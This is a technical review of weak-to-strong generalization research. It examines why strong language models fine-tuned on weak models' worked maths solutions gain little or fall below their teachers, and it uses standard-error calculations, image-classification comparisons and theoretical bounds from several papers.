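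One weak model, asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, answered in fluent pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. After training on answers like this, the strong models scored substantially lower on content than before, and their scores fell further when the weak answers were less accurate. In one case, when asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original GPT-3.5 listed several, but the trained version gave none and told the user, in pirate style, to come up with them.

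In a smaller experiment, Somerstep and colleagues collected short biographies of famous women in 52 male-dominated jobs, had a language model insert factual errors, and fine-tuned the students on the results. GPT-4o rated the accuracy of the biographies the students wrote. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average fell from 8.97 to 7.80 out of 10, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 8.76 to 6.81. The training did make the students write about women more often, as intended. When asked for stories about people in these jobs, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about women 71 percent of the time before training and every time afterwards.

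The test questions were about the same 52 women as the training data, so some of the drop in accuracy must come from the students repeating false statements they had just trained on. In maths, the test problems are new, so a student does worse only if it has learned something more general than a false fact.

### Are written solutions really the problem?

A later experiment on the same maths datasets suggests that long written labels can be better for the student than short ones. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) trained strong Deepseek models on weak labels for GSM8K and MATH, either with written reasoning or with only a final answer. Students trained on final answers alone scored below their weak teachers, while those trained with the reasoning included did considerably better.

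According to the paper, a flawed solution may still contain good steps to learn from, unlike a bare wrong answer. When the weak model answered that John had 15 roommates instead of 25, it had failed to double a number, but it added 10 and 5 correctly and set out its working in a usable form.

Classification and maths differ in both the task and the label. The Deepseek comparison kept the task the same and shortened the label, and the results got worse. The poor results on maths may therefore be due more to the difficulty of the problems, or the number of wrong answers in the training data, than to the length of the labels. Final answers to maths problems also differ from class labels because, as in chess, ruling out a wrong one doesn't reveal the right one.

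Students can learn from long and imperfect labels on other tasks too. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trained strong models on weak models' trajectories, which are records of the actions a model took while attempting an interactive task. One of its three test environments was ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. The students consistently beat the fine-tuned weak models that supplied the trajectories. Llama3-8B also learned successfully from Llama2-13B, although "weak" in that pairing means older rather than smaller.

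There is also a counterexample within maths. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored far higher than both its teacher and its own score before this training. That teacher had been specially trained to reason, while the teachers in the 2024 experiments had only learned to imitate short human solutions.

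## Does the trained model really end up worse than its weak teacher?

The trained model sometimes does end up worse than its weak teacher, but the clearest cases come from image classification. In the best-known maths example, Gemma-2b scored 11.6 percent on MATH and its student scored 10.0, a difference of eight problems, which is too small to be conclusive.

### Three separate claims

A student can disappoint by recovering little of the gap between floor and ceiling, scoring below its own prompted accuracy, or scoring below its teacher. It can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 60.2 to 52.0 percent on MATH-500 after training on the reasoning of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. It still scored almost 20 points higher than its teacher, which scored 32.2 percent.

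All six of Yang and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K and MATH support the claim that students recover little of the gap. To judge the other two claims, we need to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### Fifty problems against fifty-eight

Suppose two models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on tests of $n$ problems each. If we treat the two samples as independent, the standard error of the difference is

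$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For Gemma-2b and its student on MATH, this gives

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.100 \times 0.900}{500} + \frac{0.116 \times 0.884}{500}} \approx 0.0196$$

or about 2 percentage points. The observed difference is 1.6 points, less than one standard error, and the 95 percent interval runs from 5.4 points below the teacher to 2.2 points above it. With the same two accuracies, the test would need about 2,900 problems before the difference reached the usual threshold for significance.

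The table shows the same calculation for all of Yang and colleagues' naive students, including the one tested on OlympicArena. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

| Test and teacher | Student minus teacher | In standard errors | Student minus prompted accuracy | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | +3.87 | 2.2 | −27.44 | 14.8 |
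| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | +8.57 | 4.5 | −16.68 | 8.7 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | +1.82 | 1.0 | −0.23 | 0.1 |
| MATH, Gemma-2b | −1.60 | 0.8 | −2.60 | 1.3 |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | +1.40 | 1.0 | −5.60 | 3.2 |
| MATH, Mistral-7b | +0.80 | 0.4 | +2.60 | 1.2 |
| OlympicArena, Llama3-8b-instruct | +0.64 | 0.2 | +3.83 | 1.6 |

No student clearly scored below its teacher, though three clearly scored below their own prompted accuracy. The small gains over the teachers are also uncertain. On OlympicArena, the student solved 39 of 313 problems and the teacher solved 37, a difference of 0.6 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.6. On MATH, the three students together solved 151 problems and their three teachers solved 148.

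A paired test would be more appropriate, because student and teacher answered the same problems, but it requires the result for each problem and the paper gives only totals. Gemma-2b solved eight more problems in total, so if the student solved $k$ problems that Gemma-2b missed, Gemma-2b solved $k + 8$ that the student missed. An exact paired test would find a significant difference at the 5 percent level only if $k$ is 2 or less, which means Gemma-2b would have to have solved at least 48 of the 50 problems the student solved.

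That much overlap seems unlikely, because the problems Llama2-70b solves vary a lot between attempts. One version, trained on 1,000 of Gemma-2b's solutions, solved 14.8 percent of the MATH problems with greedy decoding but 38.8 percent at least once in ten random attempts. These calculations all leave out differences between training runs, which would add uncertainty.

### How 1.6 points became −26 percent

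The 1.6-point shortfall looks worse as a PGR because the ceiling, 17.8 percent, was only 6.2 points above Gemma-2b's score, and −1.6 divided by 6.2 is about −0.26. On GSM8K, where the gap was 46.8 points, the same shortfall would have given a PGR of about −0.03. Dividing by a small gap also magnifies noise, so on this MATH test a standard error of 2 points in the numerator becomes about 32 percentage points of PGR, before counting any uncertainty in the ceiling.

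*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* tested the same Deepseek models on 500 MATH problems and on 5,000. The weak model's accuracy fell from 11.4 percent on the smaller test to 9.34 percent on the larger one, a bigger change than the 1.6-point difference at issue here. The PGR of one student, trained on filtered solutions, fell from 120 to 99 percent. The paper concludes that 500 problems are enough. That is reasonable for this student, which beat its teacher by about ten points on both tests, but 500 problems are too few to judge a difference of 1.6 points.

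### Copying alone stops at the floor

Copying the weak teacher's mistakes can cancel the student's advantage, but it can't make the student worse than the teacher, because a student that imitated the teacher perfectly would get exactly the same score.

To see what else has to happen, we can adapt the earlier accuracy formula to open-ended answers. As before, $a$ is the teacher's accuracy and $r$ the share of its correct answers that the student matches. If $g$ is the share of the teacher's failures that the student solves, then

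$$\text{student accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)\,g$$

and the student falls below its teacher only if

$$a\,(1-r) > (1-a)\,g$$

If the student copies every wrong answer its teacher gives, $g$ is zero and the student scores $a\,r$. To score below $a$, it must also fail on some problems that its teacher solves. Gemma-2b solved 58 problems and missed 442. Its student could have reached 50, for example, by failing 20 of the 58 and solving 12 of the 442, or by failing eight of the 58 and solving none of the 442.

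A student that copies its teacher imperfectly can lose some of the teacher's correct answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses a linear regression in which a student trained on a finite number of teacher labels has too little capacity to reproduce the teacher exactly. The paper offers this as a reason why students can beat their teachers, so departing from the teacher makes a student worse only if its different answers tend to be worse than the teacher's.

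Random errors in copying the teacher lower a student's accuracy more on open-ended questions than on two-class ones. Suppose a teacher is right 70 percent of the time and a student copies it except for random slips on 10 percent of questions. With two classes, the student scores 66 percent, because a slip on a wrong label produces the right answer. In maths, it scores about 63 percent, because a slip almost never turns a wrong answer into the right one. A student that reproduced 86 percent of Gemma-2b's correct answers and got no others right would score 10.0 percent.

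Training could also damage the student's own skill. Somerstep and colleagues' theory predicts that naive fine-tuning will teach the strong model the behaviour shown in the weak answers but make it less accurate. The student could lose marks even when its working is sound, if its answer format changes and the marking program can't find the final answer. Training could also be unstable, as Yang and colleagues suspected it was with Llama3-70b.

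As an illustration, and not a finding about this student, suppose that it behaves like its teacher on some problems and like its untrained, zero-shot self on the rest. Gemma-2b scored 11.6 percent and zero-shot Llama2-70b scored 7.2. If the student is teacher-like on 64 percent of problems, chosen without regard to which behaviour would succeed, it scores

$$0.64 \times 11.6 + 0.36 \times 7.2 \approx 10.0$$

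This matches the reported score, but so would many other explanations. The illustration also assumes that the student reverts to its zero-shot behaviour. Llama2-70b scored 12.6 percent with four of Gemma-2b's solutions in its prompt. A mixture of that prompted behaviour and the teacher's would stay above the floor.

The mixture need not be random, either. Goel and colleagues suggest that a student that starts at 60 percent could reach 75 after learning from a teacher at 70 because the two have complementary knowledge, meaning that each gets some problems right that the other gets wrong. The trained student could beat both original models if it kept the better behaviour on each problem, or fall below both if it kept the worse.

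### Firmer cases in image classification

Students have fallen below their teachers more convincingly when the teacher had to label unfamiliar images. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* paired an AlexNet teacher with a DINO student, as Burns and colleagues had done. This time AlexNet had trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs but labelled corrupted ones from ImageNet-C, which covers 19 types of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. The researchers tested the student on the same type of corruption it had trained on.

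On uncorrupted photographs, this pair of models had a PGR of 74 percent. On corrupted photographs, averaged over two versions of the experiment, the student was less accurate than its teacher, AlexNet, on 11 of the 19 types of corruption. In one version, AlexNet kept its original final layer, and students were less accurate than AlexNet on six types. In the other, the researchers retrained that layer from five different random starts, and the reported PGR was negative on 14 types, although the accuracies for one of these, fog, were slightly higher for the student.

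The table gives some results from the version with retrained teachers. Accuracies are percentages averaged over five runs, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Corruption | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 9.56 ± 0.36 | 7.82 ± 0.33 | 31.80 | −7.8% |
| Zoom blur | 16.02 ± 0.35 | 14.66 ± 0.28 | 40.64 | −5.4% |
| Frost | 10.50 ± 0.41 | 9.28 ± 0.66 | 36.88 | −4.3% |
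| JPEG compression | 35.74 ± 0.48 | 35.02 ± 0.35 | 53.16 | −4.4% |
| Brightness | 40.64 ± 0.36 | 43.72 ± 0.50 | 58.90 | +16.9% |

The evidence that the student ends up worse than its teacher is strongest for glass blur. The student finished 1.74 points below its teacher, about five times the standard deviation of either score, and it was also well below its teacher in the other version of the experiment. The shortfall is almost the same size as the one on MATH and much better supported, but the PGR is only −8 percent because the ceiling was 22 points above the teacher.

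Most of the students that did worse than their teachers had very inaccurate teachers. In the version with AlexNet's original final layer, the teacher was less than 11 percent accurate in all six cases where the student did worse, and in only one of the other 13. Gemma-2b's accuracy on MATH is close to that level. In the other version, students also did slightly worse than teachers that were 36 or 38 percent accurate.

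Natural changes in the images gave mixed results. With satellite photographs from a different period, the student averaged 25.68 percent and the teacher 26.18, a difference well within the variation between runs. The largest shortfall came from wildlife photographs, in an experiment where each teacher had trained on a different group of camera locations. The teachers averaged 53.80 percent and the naive student 48.41 over ten runs. The size of this drop is uncertain because the paper gives no standard deviation for the comparison, and teachers in its main wildlife experiment varied by 6.6 points.

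Unfamiliar data didn't have this effect on language models. In the same paper, naive students beat their teachers in every text-classification and preference experiment, though some of the margins were tiny. For example, a small Qwen model trained on Indian medical exam questions scored 25.7 percent on American ones, and the student trained on its labels scored 26.0. The best language example of a student below its teacher is still the Qwen reward model on HelpSteer3, which lost three points after training on labels that contain no reasoning.

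### Other reasoning experiments

Some other reasoning students have scored below their teachers, but only by a few questions. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning scored 57.5 percent on a set of AMC competition problems, while its teacher scored 65.0. Every score on that test is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests that the test has 40 problems and the student got three fewer right. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the student scored 28.28 percent and the teacher 28.79, which fits a difference of one question in 198. The student beat its teacher on the other three tests, including MATH-500.

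The AMC result also shows that PGR can be high even when the student finishes below its teacher. The paper uses a version of PGR in which the ceiling is the strong model after reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct answers. That ceiling scored 60.0, below the teacher's 65.0. The student's gain over the teacher and the gap between the ceiling and the teacher were therefore both negative, and dividing the first by the second gave +150 percent.

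The final-answer students in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* are weak evidence that a trained model ends up worse than its teacher. On GSM8K, the student scored 13.64 percent and the teacher 14.6, a difference of about 13 problems out of 1,319, or 0.7 standard errors. On MATH, the paper reports 11.4 percent for the student and 14.6 for the teacher. But the teacher and ceiling scores are identical to those for GSM8K, and the PGR printed beneath them doesn't match the scores, so at least one of the figures is probably a copying error.

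In that paper, the students that trained on complete worked solutions beat their teachers in all four experiments. With Llama 3 models, the gains were 0.4 points on GSM8K and 3.4 on MATH, both small enough to be due to chance. With Deepseek models, they were 14.0 points on GSM8K and 5.4 on MATH, or about 7.3 and 2.5 standard errors.

The Deepseek experiment on MATH is the closest available check on the Gemma-2b result. It used the same 6,000 training questions and the same number of test problems, and its teacher was about as accurate, at 11.4 percent. Its ceiling was also similar, at 19.6 percent. The student scored 16.8 percent. The models and training settings were different, so this doesn't prove that the Gemma-2b result was chance, but it does show that a student can score higher than a teacher this weak on these problems.

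## Why might wrong solutions do more harm than wrong class labels?

A wrong label does the most harm when the student can learn to predict the mistake. Scattered mistakes largely cancel out in training, whether the labels are classes or numbers, so a low share of correct labels can't by itself explain why students gain so little from worked solutions. The kinds of mistakes weak models make in maths, and how students learn them from written solutions, may matter more.

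### Random and systematic errors

Take a group of film reviews that look alike to the student, and let $q$ be the share of them labelled positive. If the student gives "positive" a probability of $p$ for the whole group, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = q$, so the best-fitting student gives each class a probability equal to its share of the labels. This is why the student models trained by Burns and colleagues could overcome randomly flipped labels. With 30 percent flipped, the true class still has the larger share of the labels in every group that the student can tell apart, so picking the more probable class is always right.

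Random label errors average out only when there are enough similar examples. If each review's label has an independent 30 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of labels will be wrong about 16 percent of the time with five similar reviews, and less than 3 percent of the time with 21. A strong model may cope better with random errors partly because it recognizes more examples as similar.

Now suppose a teacher takes sarcasm literally and mislabels every sarcastic review but no others. If 30 percent of the reviews are sarcastic, its labels are again 70 percent accurate. But a student that can recognize sarcasm fits the labels best by treating sarcastic reviews as a separate group and getting all of them wrong. A student that can't recognize sarcasm would do better, because it couldn't predict which labels are wrong.

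Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the usual theories of label noise don't fit this kind of training. Those theories assume that a random process corrupts the labels, but a weak model's label depends only on the question. The weak model's errors are random only in the sense that the student can't predict them.

### When there are many possible answers

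The same calculation works for any number of answers. The best-fitting student gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the labels, so it ranks the most common answer first even if that answer is well short of a majority. Suppose a teacher answers some kind of question correctly 25 percent of the time. If no single wrong answer makes up more than 5 percent of the labels, the student still ranks the right answer first, but if one wrong answer makes up 40 percent, the student ranks that one first instead.

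Random errors should do less harm on open-ended questions than on two-class questions, because on a two-class question, a teacher that is right 25 percent of the time gives the same wrong answer the other 75 percent.

Maths problems often share a method but rarely an answer. In the roommates problem from Yang and colleagues, the weak model's solution skipped the word "twice" and added five to Bob's 10. If Bob had seven roommates, the same mistake would give 12 instead of 19. A single rule produces both wrong answers, so a student trained on many such labels could fit them by learning to skip "twice".

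If the weak model had written $10 + 5 = 16$ instead, the strong model would have had no such rule to learn unless the weak model often got that sum wrong. The roommates problem is the only example Yang and colleagues give, so we can't tell from it how often their weak models ignored "twice" or how many of their other errors followed a pattern. But the strong model could solve the problem. After training on a filtered set of solutions, it got 25 in two ways, once by arithmetic and once by writing John's number as $2x + 5$.

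### What a written solution changes

A systematic error can outnumber the right answer much more easily in written solutions than in two-class labels. If a two-class teacher is right more than half the time on every kind of question, the right label is always in the majority. But only about 11 percent of Gemma-2b's MATH solutions were right, so any single mistake that appears in more than 11 percent of its solutions to a typical kind of problem is more common than the right method. The share of wrong targets may not be the whole explanation, because the student trained on Mistral-7b's labels also gained little on GSM8K, where most of those labels were probably right.

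A written solution shows only one of the teacher's possible choices, while a soft label gives the probability of each. Suppose a teacher is 55 percent likely to ignore the word "twice" and 45 percent likely to double the number. A soft label would show the student that the two are nearly tied, and a student that leaned towards doubling after pretraining might keep doing so. With greedy decoding, the teacher ignores "twice" every time, so its labels give no sign of the 45 percent. Sampling at temperature 1 would preserve the split across many problems, though each solution would still show only one choice. Chess is a middle case because its labels were short but also came from greedy decoding.

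The loss covers every token of the working as well as the answer, so the student learns faulty steps directly. At each position, the best-fitting student gives a token a probability equal to how often it came next in the teacher's solutions that began the same way. In the roommates solution, the harm therefore occurs mainly where the model starts to write $10 + 5$ instead of $2 \times 10$. Writing 15 after that is correct arithmetic, which the student can learn from.

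Training on every token can also keep the student from giving the teacher's most common answer. Suppose 40 percent of the teacher's solutions start with step B and reach the right answer, while 60 percent start with step A and split evenly between three wrong answers. The right answer is twice as common as any other, but a student that matched these shares would start with A under greedy decoding and get the problem wrong. Sampling many solutions from this student and taking the most common answer would give the right answer.

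Errors accumulate over the steps of a solution. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the answer, it solves an eight-step problem with probability $0.9^8$, or about 0.43. Reducing the accuracy of each step from 95 to 90 percent lowers the model's accuracy by five points on one-step problems and by 23 points on eight-step problems.

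Because errors accumulate over steps, small losses in accuracy per step look large on whole problems, but so do small gains. If every GSM8K problem took eight steps, the most that its problems usually need, Gemma-2b's 25.17 percent would correspond to about 84.2 percent accuracy per step, its student's 29.04 percent to 85.7, and the ceiling's 71.95 percent to 96.0. Measured per step, the student would have recovered about 13 percent of the gap between Gemma-2b and the ceiling, compared with 8 percent on whole problems. Accumulation therefore makes the result look somewhat worse, but the student learned little even on single steps.

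Current reasoning models often check and revise their earlier steps, so multiplying per-step accuracies underestimates their accuracy on whole solutions. If a model corrects half of its mistakes, 90 percent accuracy per step becomes 95 percent, and its accuracy over eight steps rises from 43 to 66 percent.

Even for older models, a faulty step didn't always lead to a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues kept Llama2-7b's GSM8K solutions only when the final answers matched the prompted strong model's. Of these, 89.82 percent had the right answer, but GPT-4o judged only 72.50 percent to have error-free working. If GPT-4o's judgments were correct, roughly one in six of the kept solutions reached the right answer despite a mistake. Some of these mistakes may have been harmless or cancelled out, so this isn't direct evidence of self-correction.

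Training on weak solutions could also make the strong model less likely to correct its own mistakes. The weak models learned from reference solutions that normally go straight to the answer. If their own solutions do the same, the strong model's training data will contain many examples of continuing after a mistake and few of going back to fix one.

### Correcting a label from its neighbours

Lang and colleagues analyse how a student can correct its teacher even when the errors aren't random. Each example has neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same review. If the student gives a review and its paraphrase the same answer, and the teacher labelled only the paraphrase correctly, the student can't match both labels. When most mislabelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours, such a student can't copy the teacher's mistakes without also getting many correctly labelled examples wrong.

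Their theorem turns this into a limit on the student's error within each class. Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate in that class, $d$ the share of examples on which student and teacher disagree, and $u$ the share on which the student changes its answer between neighbours. The number $c$ measures how well correct and incorrect labels are connected. With $c = 0.9$, for example, any relevant set containing half of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among more than 45 percent of the mislabelled ones. Then, if $d$ and $u$ are small enough,

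$$\text{student error} \le \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,u + d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 20 percent of a class, the student disagrees with the teacher on 20 percent, $c$ is 0.9, and the student never changes its answer between neighbours. The student's error is then at most $0.20 + 0.20 \times (1 - 1.35) = 0.13$, which is lower than the teacher's.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews from IMDb. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of each review. The table shows the results for reviews that the rule labelled. The student's error is from the worst of five training runs.

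| True class | Measured $c$ | Teacher's error | Limit from a tighter version of the theorem | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, where the connections were weaker. The result also depends on how the student represents the reviews. A classifier that only counts words could reproduce the rule exactly by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible", and it would then learn nothing beyond the rule.

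Worked solutions fit these assumptions poorly. The theorem assumes a fixed set of classes and a teacher that is wrong on less than half of each class. Gemma-2b was far from meeting the second condition on MATH. Individual answers would also make poor classes, because problems that share an answer, such as 25, have little else in common.

Neighbours are also less likely to help. Rewording the roommates problem doesn't change its answer, but a model that ignores "twice" in one version may well ignore it in the others, giving all the neighbours the same wrong label. The correction would have to come from problems that use the same method and that the teacher solves correctly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and attributes the student's improvement to "overlap" examples, which contain both a pattern the weak model can use and a harder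 one only the strong model can use. In maths, this might be a problem that the teacher can solve by simple addition but whose wording also teaches the student something about harder problems.

### How much can disagreement guarantee?

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student must beat its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. They call this disagreement the misfit. The result applies to regression, where a model predicts a number and its error is the average squared difference from the target:

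$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

The proof treats the teacher, the student and the truth as points, with squared error as squared distance. Training picks the student from a set of functions, choosing the one closest to the teacher. If the truth is also in the set, and the set is convex (any weighted average of two members is also a member), then every point on the straight line from the student to the truth is in the set too. None of these points is closer to the teacher than the student is, so the angle at the student between the teacher and the truth must be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, if the teacher is 5 units from the truth and the student is 4 units from the teacher, the student is at most 3 units from the truth, because $25 - 16 = 9$.

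Charikar and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, and on predictions of molecules' physical properties. On one molecular dataset, they trained students with eight different teachers. The student with the lowest value of teacher error minus misfit also had the lowest true error. That true error was 1.07, however, above the simple inequality's limit of 0.90. A more general version of the theorem allows for this because it adds terms for limited data and for a truth that the student can't represent exactly.

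They also swapped the two models, so the better one taught the worse one. The misfit then matched the accuracy the student lost, rather than the accuracy it gained. Disagreement with the teacher helps only when the student can represent a function close to the truth.

The MATH experiments are furthest from the theory here. Llama2-70b solved only 17.8 percent of the problems even after training on correct solutions, so that training method could not bring the model close to the truth. The set of models that training could produce wasn't convex either, since averaging two rank-8 corrections can give one of rank 16. The set is convex when training changes only a final linear layer.

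Charikar and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover classification or non-convex sets. Some later papers relax these limits:

- *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* extends the result to cross-entropy and so to classification. To deal with non-convex sets, it considers mixtures of $k$ strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks as $k$ grows.
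- *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives an explicit formula for the leftover error. The student is certain to win only if the misfit is larger than this error.
- Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show for classification that the difference between the student's and teacher's errors, in either direction, is at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement.

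The last of these results shows that a student can gain less when it disagrees less with its teacher, and naive fine-tuning reduces that disagreement. A student that fits its teacher very closely can't be much better or worse than the teacher, which is consistent with the maths students finishing close to their teachers. However, Yao and colleagues measure error by the probabilities that models assign, so their limit doesn't carry over to the accuracy of final answers. Even if we treat each token as a classification, a small change in the probability of one early token can change the whole solution.

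### A biased teacher leaves a biased student

Somerstep and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They treat a strong model as a mixture of behaviours, such as answering as a standard assistant or as a pirate. The trainer wants one of these behaviours, and the strong model could already do it well if it identified which one to use. The weak teacher's answers show the right behaviour, but some of their content is wrong.

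To make this tractable, they represent each behaviour as a linear function with a list of coefficients, $\beta_k$. The untrained model averages the behaviours with weights $\alpha_k$, and $k^*$ is the desired one. The teacher has its own coefficients, $\beta^w$. Fine-tuning fits the weak labels while a penalty of strength $\eta$ pulls the student back towards the untrained model, standing in for the fact that real fine-tuning is brief and may change only some of the weights. (The paper's definition puts a minus sign before the penalty, but its proof uses a plus, as the argument needs.) Their Proposition 3.2 then gives a minimum for the student's expected error:

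$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \epsilon_w^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \epsilon_s^2 + \frac{\eta}{(1+\eta)^2}\,(1-\alpha_{k^*})(1-\beta_{k^*}^\top\beta^w)$$

Here $\epsilon_w^2$ is the teacher's squared bias and $\epsilon_s^2$ is the untrained strong model's squared bias. Bias is the part of the error that remains no matter how much data there is.

For a case in numbers, let the desired behaviour be $(1, 0, 0)$ and let the strong model have one other behaviour, $(0, 1, 0)$, with equal weights. The untrained model is then $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. Let the teacher be $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$. Measuring error as the squared distance between coefficients, as the proof does, the teacher's bias is 0.40 and the untrained model's is 0.50. With $\eta = 1$, the formula gives a minimum of

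$$0.25 \times 0.40 + 0.25 \times 0.50 + 0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.25$$

The student ends up halfway between the two models, at $(0.65, 0.25, 0.3)$, with a squared bias of 0.275. With $\eta = 0$, it copies the teacher and has a squared bias of 0.40. More weak labels won't reduce either figure.

This student is better than both its teacher and the untrained model, so the proposition doesn't imply that a student will do worse than its teacher. It also doesn't contradict Charikar and colleagues, who compare the student with its teacher, whereas Somerstep and colleagues study how far the student remains from the truth. In this example, the strong model already contained a perfect version of the desired behaviour, but naive fine-tuning failed to isolate it.

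If the teacher's errors are random instead, a student trained without the penalty has no bias. It needs more data than it would with correct labels, but it can still reach the right answer, as it can with randomly flipped class labels.

The same theoretical model may explain why weak demonstrations can work better than fine-tuning. The strong model uses them only to infer which behaviour the trainer wants, then answers with its own knowledge. Under the paper's assumptions, the error from choosing the wrong behaviour shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

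Worked solutions don't strictly meet these assumptions. A language model isn't linear, its behaviours aren't separate (the proposition requires them to be orthogonal), and a maths solution doesn't divide cleanly into a style to copy and content to ignore. In the pirate task, the desired behaviour is independent of accuracy, but in maths the trainer wants correct solutions, so a teacher that is mostly wrong may give a poor indication of the desired behaviour. For maths, the proposition is useful for its distinction between bias and noise, and for its prediction that extra data removes only the noise.

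### What else differs between the experiments

The comparison that motivates these explanations doesn't cleanly test any of them, because the main classification and maths studies differ in much more than the form of their labels.

| | Burns and colleagues, language tasks | Yang and colleagues, GSM8K and MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Largest student | GPT-4 | Llama2-70b |
| Weights trained | All | A low-rank correction |
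| Labels | The teacher's probabilities | One written solution per question |
| Length of training | Up to two epochs | Two epochs on GSM8K, three on MATH |
| Score from guessing | 50% | Close to zero |

The choice of models probably isn't the main reason for the difference. Goel and colleagues still recovered nearly half of the gap in classification with small open models, although they used the confidence term. Low-rank training alone is also unlikely to explain the difference, since low-rank training on correct solutions raised Llama2-70b to 72 percent on GSM8K.

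The stopping point is harder to rule out as a cause of the poor maths results. On language tasks, ideal early stopping would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR. Yang and colleagues instead trained for a fixed three passes through 6,000 MATH solutions, which took 2,250 updates in batches of eight. If students pick up useful behaviour first and their teacher's mistakes later, training for too long could explain some of the poor results. The absence of soft labels could have a similar effect, and the two problems may make each other worse.

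A better comparison would use the same two models and the same problems in two tasks. In one, the teacher would judge whether a proposed solution is correct, and in the other it would solve the problem itself. The student would train on hard labels both times, with the same number of examples and the same stopping rule. If the student gained much more from the judgements, the subject matter couldn't be the reason.

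It would still be difficult to make the labels equally good. A teacher that judges solutions with 60 percent accuracy is only slightly better than a coin toss, while one that solves 60 percent of the problems is fairly skilled. Two teachers matched on accuracy would therefore differ greatly in skill.

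## Is the harm done by wrong answers, wrong steps or unfamiliar wording?

Wrong answers do part of the harm, but a student can lose a lot of accuracy even when most of its teacher's answers are right. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues retrained Llama2-70b on several subsets of the GSM8K solutions. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, two students finished 16 points apart even though their training data had the same questions and final answers and differed only in who had written the solutions.

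### Keeping only the correct answers

The simplest test is to discard every weak-model solution with a wrong final answer. Yang and colleagues used this filter only for analysis, because it requires knowing the correct answers. The table gives the student's test accuracy in percent, next to its accuracy when prompted with four of the same teacher's solutions.

| Dataset | Teacher | All weak solutions | Correct answers only | Prompted accuracy |
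|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2b | 29.04 | 46.40 | 56.48 |
| GSM8K | Llama2-7b | 42.38 | 54.21 | 59.06 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7b | 61.33 | 67.55 | 61.56 |
| MATH | Gemma-2b | 10.00 | 15.60 | 12.60 |
| MATH | Mistral-7b | 14.40 | 16.60 | 11.80 |

The filter helped most where the teacher was worst. On MATH, it cut the training set for the student taught by Gemma-2b from 6,000 solutions to 644, and the student solved 78 problems instead of 50, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. That was also well above the 58 that Gemma-2b had solved itself.

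Removing wrong answers also leaves fewer, easier questions and shortens the training run. On MATH, the student received about 240 weight updates instead of 2,250. A long run doesn't seem harmful in itself, at least on GSM8K. There, Llama2-70b answered the questions with four of Gemma-2b's solutions in its prompt, then trained on its own solutions without filtering them. It scored 58.61 percent, slightly above its prompted accuracy, even though more than 40 percent of the solutions it trained on were probably wrong.

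Much of the harm also remained after filtering, and wrong final answers can't explain that remainder. On GSM8K, Gemma-2b's student was trained only on solutions with correct final answers, yet it scored 10 points below its own prompted accuracy. Llama2-7b's student scored 5 points below.

### Same questions and answers, different text

The agreement filter keeps only the questions on which the weak model and the prompted strong model reach the same answer, so each remaining question has two solutions, one from each model. Yang and colleagues trained one student on the weak model's solutions and another on the strong model's own. These are the GSM8K results, in percent.

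| Teacher | Trained on weak text | Trained on own text | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 42.91 | 59.21 | +16.30 | 8.5 |
| Llama2-7b | 53.68 | 61.71 | +8.03 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7b | 65.96 | 65.43 | −0.53 | 0.3 |

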